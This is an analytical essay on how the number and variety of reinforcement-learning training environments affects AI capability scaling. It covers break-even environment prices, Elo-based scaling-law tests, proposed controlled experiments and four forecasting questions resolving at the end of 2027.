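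Variants within a world have some value. If the effects of worlds and variants multiply, and variants follow the exponent of 0.28 that He and colleagues found for structures, twice as many worlds with five times as many variants in each would cut the loss by about 53%. The exponent a developer measures for "environments" therefore blends the two effects, in proportions that depend on how its collection grew. In software repair, He and colleagues attribute 87% of the weight to worlds and 13% to structures, which gives a blended exponent of 0.42, compared with a measured 0.39. A lab that expanded mainly through variants would measure a lower exponent, even though nothing about learning had changed.

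### Forty dollars or twenty thousand

Small experiments can badly mislead buyers about what an environment is worth. A $20,000 website replica costs 500 times the break-even price of about $40 that He and colleagues calculated. Taken at face value, that calculation implies that labs are wasting nearly all the money they spend on such replicas.

But the two prices belong to budgets of very different sizes. The compute budgets of He and colleagues ranged from about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32 times that, or 7.7 × 10¹⁹. In their cost model, generating one environment takes 3% of the smallest budget, so at $4.10 per environment, the smallest budget is worth about $137 and the largest about $4,400. A $20,000 website would cost more than four times as much as their largest experiment. An RL run on the scale of a leading pretraining run in 2025 would use about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly eight million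 times their largest budget.

The formula K·W^(−a)·C^(−b) shows how the break-even price should change with scale. One more world lowers the loss by a proportion a/W, and one more dollar of compute lowers it by b/C, with C now in dollars. The two are equally good purchases when a world costs

p = (a/b)·(C/W)

The break-even price is therefore proportional to the compute spending per world. If the two exponents are equal, a developer with $4,400 of compute and 11 worlds should pay up to $400 for another world. A developer with $100 million of compute and 1,000 worlds should pay up to $100,000. Once that developer has 10,000 worlds, the limit falls to $10,000, so the website replica is no longer worth its price.

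These figures do not reproduce the $40, because He and colleagues compare worlds with tasks and variants as well as with compute. The figures also depend on the exponents staying the same across eight million-fold differences in compute, which nobody has tested. The units differ too, since some replicas support hundreds of tasks. The comparison shows that forecasters should not apply a break-even price from one budget to another, but it cannot show whether labs pay too much.

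### How far a prediction should reach

A measured exponent is trustworthy when it predicts results that researchers did not use to fit it. Two studies of RL compute offer a standard for this, although neither varied the number of environments.

Khatri and colleagues' study is usually called ScaleRL, after the training recipe it recommends. They fit the success rate R to training compute C with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

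where R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, B is the steepness and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The formula separates changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner. This matters because the two can conflict. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on the length of answers from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000, training progressed more slowly at first but approached a higher ceiling. A short experiment would have favoured the lower limit. Wider collections of environments, or longer tasks, could easily behave the same way.

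The extrapolation from 50,000 GPU-hours to 100,000 covered only one doubling. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve predicts how a run will continue but doesn't show how well the model's skills will transfer.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks on Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels. They fitted scaling laws to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, then tested the predictions on runs ten and a hundred times as large as the biggest of these.

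#### A score that moves smoothly

The average score in a game is a poor guide, because a small improvement in skill may earn nothing for a long time and then unlock a large reward. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues therefore used a version of Elo, the rating system from chess. Each pair of agents plays the same set of levels separately, and on each level the agent with the higher score wins. The ratings come from the share of levels each agent wins. An agent rated d points higher should win a share of

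1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In Starpilot, the rating rose by about 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with ten times the compute won about 80% of levels.

At ten times the compute, the predicted Elo ratings were off by 41 points in one game and 45 in the other, or about 6 percentage points in the share of wins. At a hundred times the compute, they were about 80 points too high in both games, or 11 percentage points. The law for Elo was much more accurate in both games than a similar law for the average score.

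The last step in Craftax is less encouraging than the totals. Going from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations with the recommended network sizes added about 123 points, while the law implied 224. The curve may have begun to flatten. If so, forecasts that extend the straight line would be further off with each step.

Elo also has no fixed meaning outside the group of agents compared, as Zheng, Lyle and colleagues acknowledge. A company that wants to know how often an agent will file an expense report correctly can't learn this from an Elo rating. For such work, the negative logarithm of the success rate is a reasonable compromise if the test includes enough tasks of moderate difficulty, because the measure is infinite when the success rate is zero.

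#### Regions where more is worse

In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and beat it again at 10¹⁵. The likely reason is that agents first learned to fight enemies and then learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more reward and does not require fighting. They gave up the first skill as they learned the second, so they did not need a larger network, and the smaller one got more practice for the same compute.

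Two measurements in that region would have suggested a scaling law with the wrong sign. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues left the lowest budget out of some of their fits for Craftax, and they doubt that one scaling law applies to every RL environment. Forecasters should also expect such dips in experiments with more worlds. The fall in success that Zhu and colleagues found beyond 60 image environments could be temporary or permanent, and finding out would require runs with more environments and more practice.

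By this standard, the evidence on environments is at an early stage. The best test by He and colleagues predicted a result at four times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and their estimates for worlds rest on at most eleven repositories. A stronger test would be to predict the result with 80 worlds and publish the prediction before starting the run. With eight worlds, their model repaired 26% of bugs in unfamiliar repositories. If the exponent of 0.44 holds and there is no floor, the same model should repair about 61% with 80 worlds and the same number of variants of each. With a floor of 0.5, it should repair about 45%.

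### Experiments that would isolate the effect

The cleanest test is for a developer to train the same base model twice with equal compute, once on a smaller collection of environments and once on a larger one. Repeating both runs with ten times the compute would show whether extra environments help more as compute grows. The developer would then test all four models in environments that none of them was trained on.

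In such an experiment, the developer should tune each run separately and repeat it from several random starts. In the DeepMind study, the best batch size (the amount of experience used in each update) grew about 2.5-fold in Starpilot and 1.8-fold in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. If a wider collection also works best with different settings, reusing the old ones would make it look worse than it is.

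The test must also be large. Each model needs about 2,200 independent test tasks for a three-point difference near 50% success to be twice its standard error. Bugs in the same repository tend to be easy or hard together, so 2,200 bugs from five repositories would carry much less information than 2,200 from 200 repositories.

Academic groups could run a smaller version with an open-weight model and public tasks such as Prime Intellect's. They might train on 10,000 bugs in each run, drawn from 10, 100 or 1,000 repositories. With the same set-up, they could produce the missing curve for task length by holding the repositories constant and moving compute from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks.

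#### Models that share a base

Outsiders can rarely run experiments on the largest models, but they can compare released models built on the same base. OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series are the obvious example, if SemiAnalysis is right that they were all built on GPT-4o. Comparing models with a shared base removes most of the effect of pretraining, but it doesn't separate the effects of RL compute, algorithms and environments.

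A developer could separate the effect of more compute from that of other changes with little extra work by publishing results from partway through training. If the newer model is already better than the older one after the same amount of RL, the difference must come from its tasks, environments or algorithm. If it is better only after further training, compute is the simpler explanation.

#### Domains that gained environments late

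Labs built environments for mathematics and coding first, and a founder told Barber and Denain that environments for office work would "explode" in 2026. A forecaster can use this staggered timing as a natural experiment, by measuring how much faster models improve at office work after the environments arrive and subtracting any speedup over the same period in a domain that still has few.

Odds are a better scale than percentages for comparing these gains, because percentage gains shrink as success approaches 100%. Suppose success at office work rises from 20% to 50%, which quadruples the odds, while success in the comparison domain rises from 50% to 67%, which doubles them. Forecasters would then attribute the remaining twofold increase to the extra environments.

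The estimate is accurate only if both domains would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Labs choose domains where they expect quick progress, so it is probably too high. Transfer lowers the estimate. If office environments also make models better at the comparison domain, subtracting that improvement removes part of the effect that proponents of variety predict. The method is therefore better at measuring the value of direct practice than the value of variety.

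### Four questions with answers

Forecasting questions need measurements precise enough to settle them. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that this was too conservative. Yet the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covered her whole range, so forecasters could not have used that measurement to tell a good forecast from a bad one. A useful threshold has to be far enough from today's value that ordinary measurement noise will not determine the answer.

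The following questions would close on December 31, 2027.

1. What exponent for worlds will the first public study with at least 100 training worlds report? The study must also train the same model on 10 or fewer worlds, keep RL compute within 10% across runs, and test on worlds outside the training set. If it gives no exponent, the answer is log(L₁/L₂) / log(W₂/W₁), where L₁ and L₂ are the negative logarithms of the success rates with the smallest number of worlds, W₁, and the largest, W₂. The question is void if no such study appears. An answer near 0.44 would extend the result of He and colleagues tenfold, while one near 0.1 would mean that the early gains had not lasted.

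2. Will any study correctly predict the effect of ten times as many worlds? It counts if the fit excluded the larger runs, the predicted gain over the largest fitted run was at least 10 percentage points, and the measured success rate came within 5 points of the prediction. The minimum gain is there because anyone can predict a flat curve.

3. Will METR estimate a 50% time horizon above 300 hours for any public model? METR's central estimate decides, and a published lower bound above 300 hours also counts. Starting from a 40-hour work week in November 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months would give about 530 hours and the long-run rate of 196 days about 170. This question tests only the overall trend, but it becomes informative about inputs if the supply of new worlds slows while compute keeps growing.

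4. Will a leading developer publish an equal-compute comparison of two collections of environments? The developer must have one of the ten highest-rated models on Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time. Both runs must start from the same base model and use at least 10²³ operations of RL, more than a thousand times the largest budget of He and colleagues. The developer must also disclose the number of distinct worlds in each collection and test on others. A count of environments or sandboxes would not be enough.
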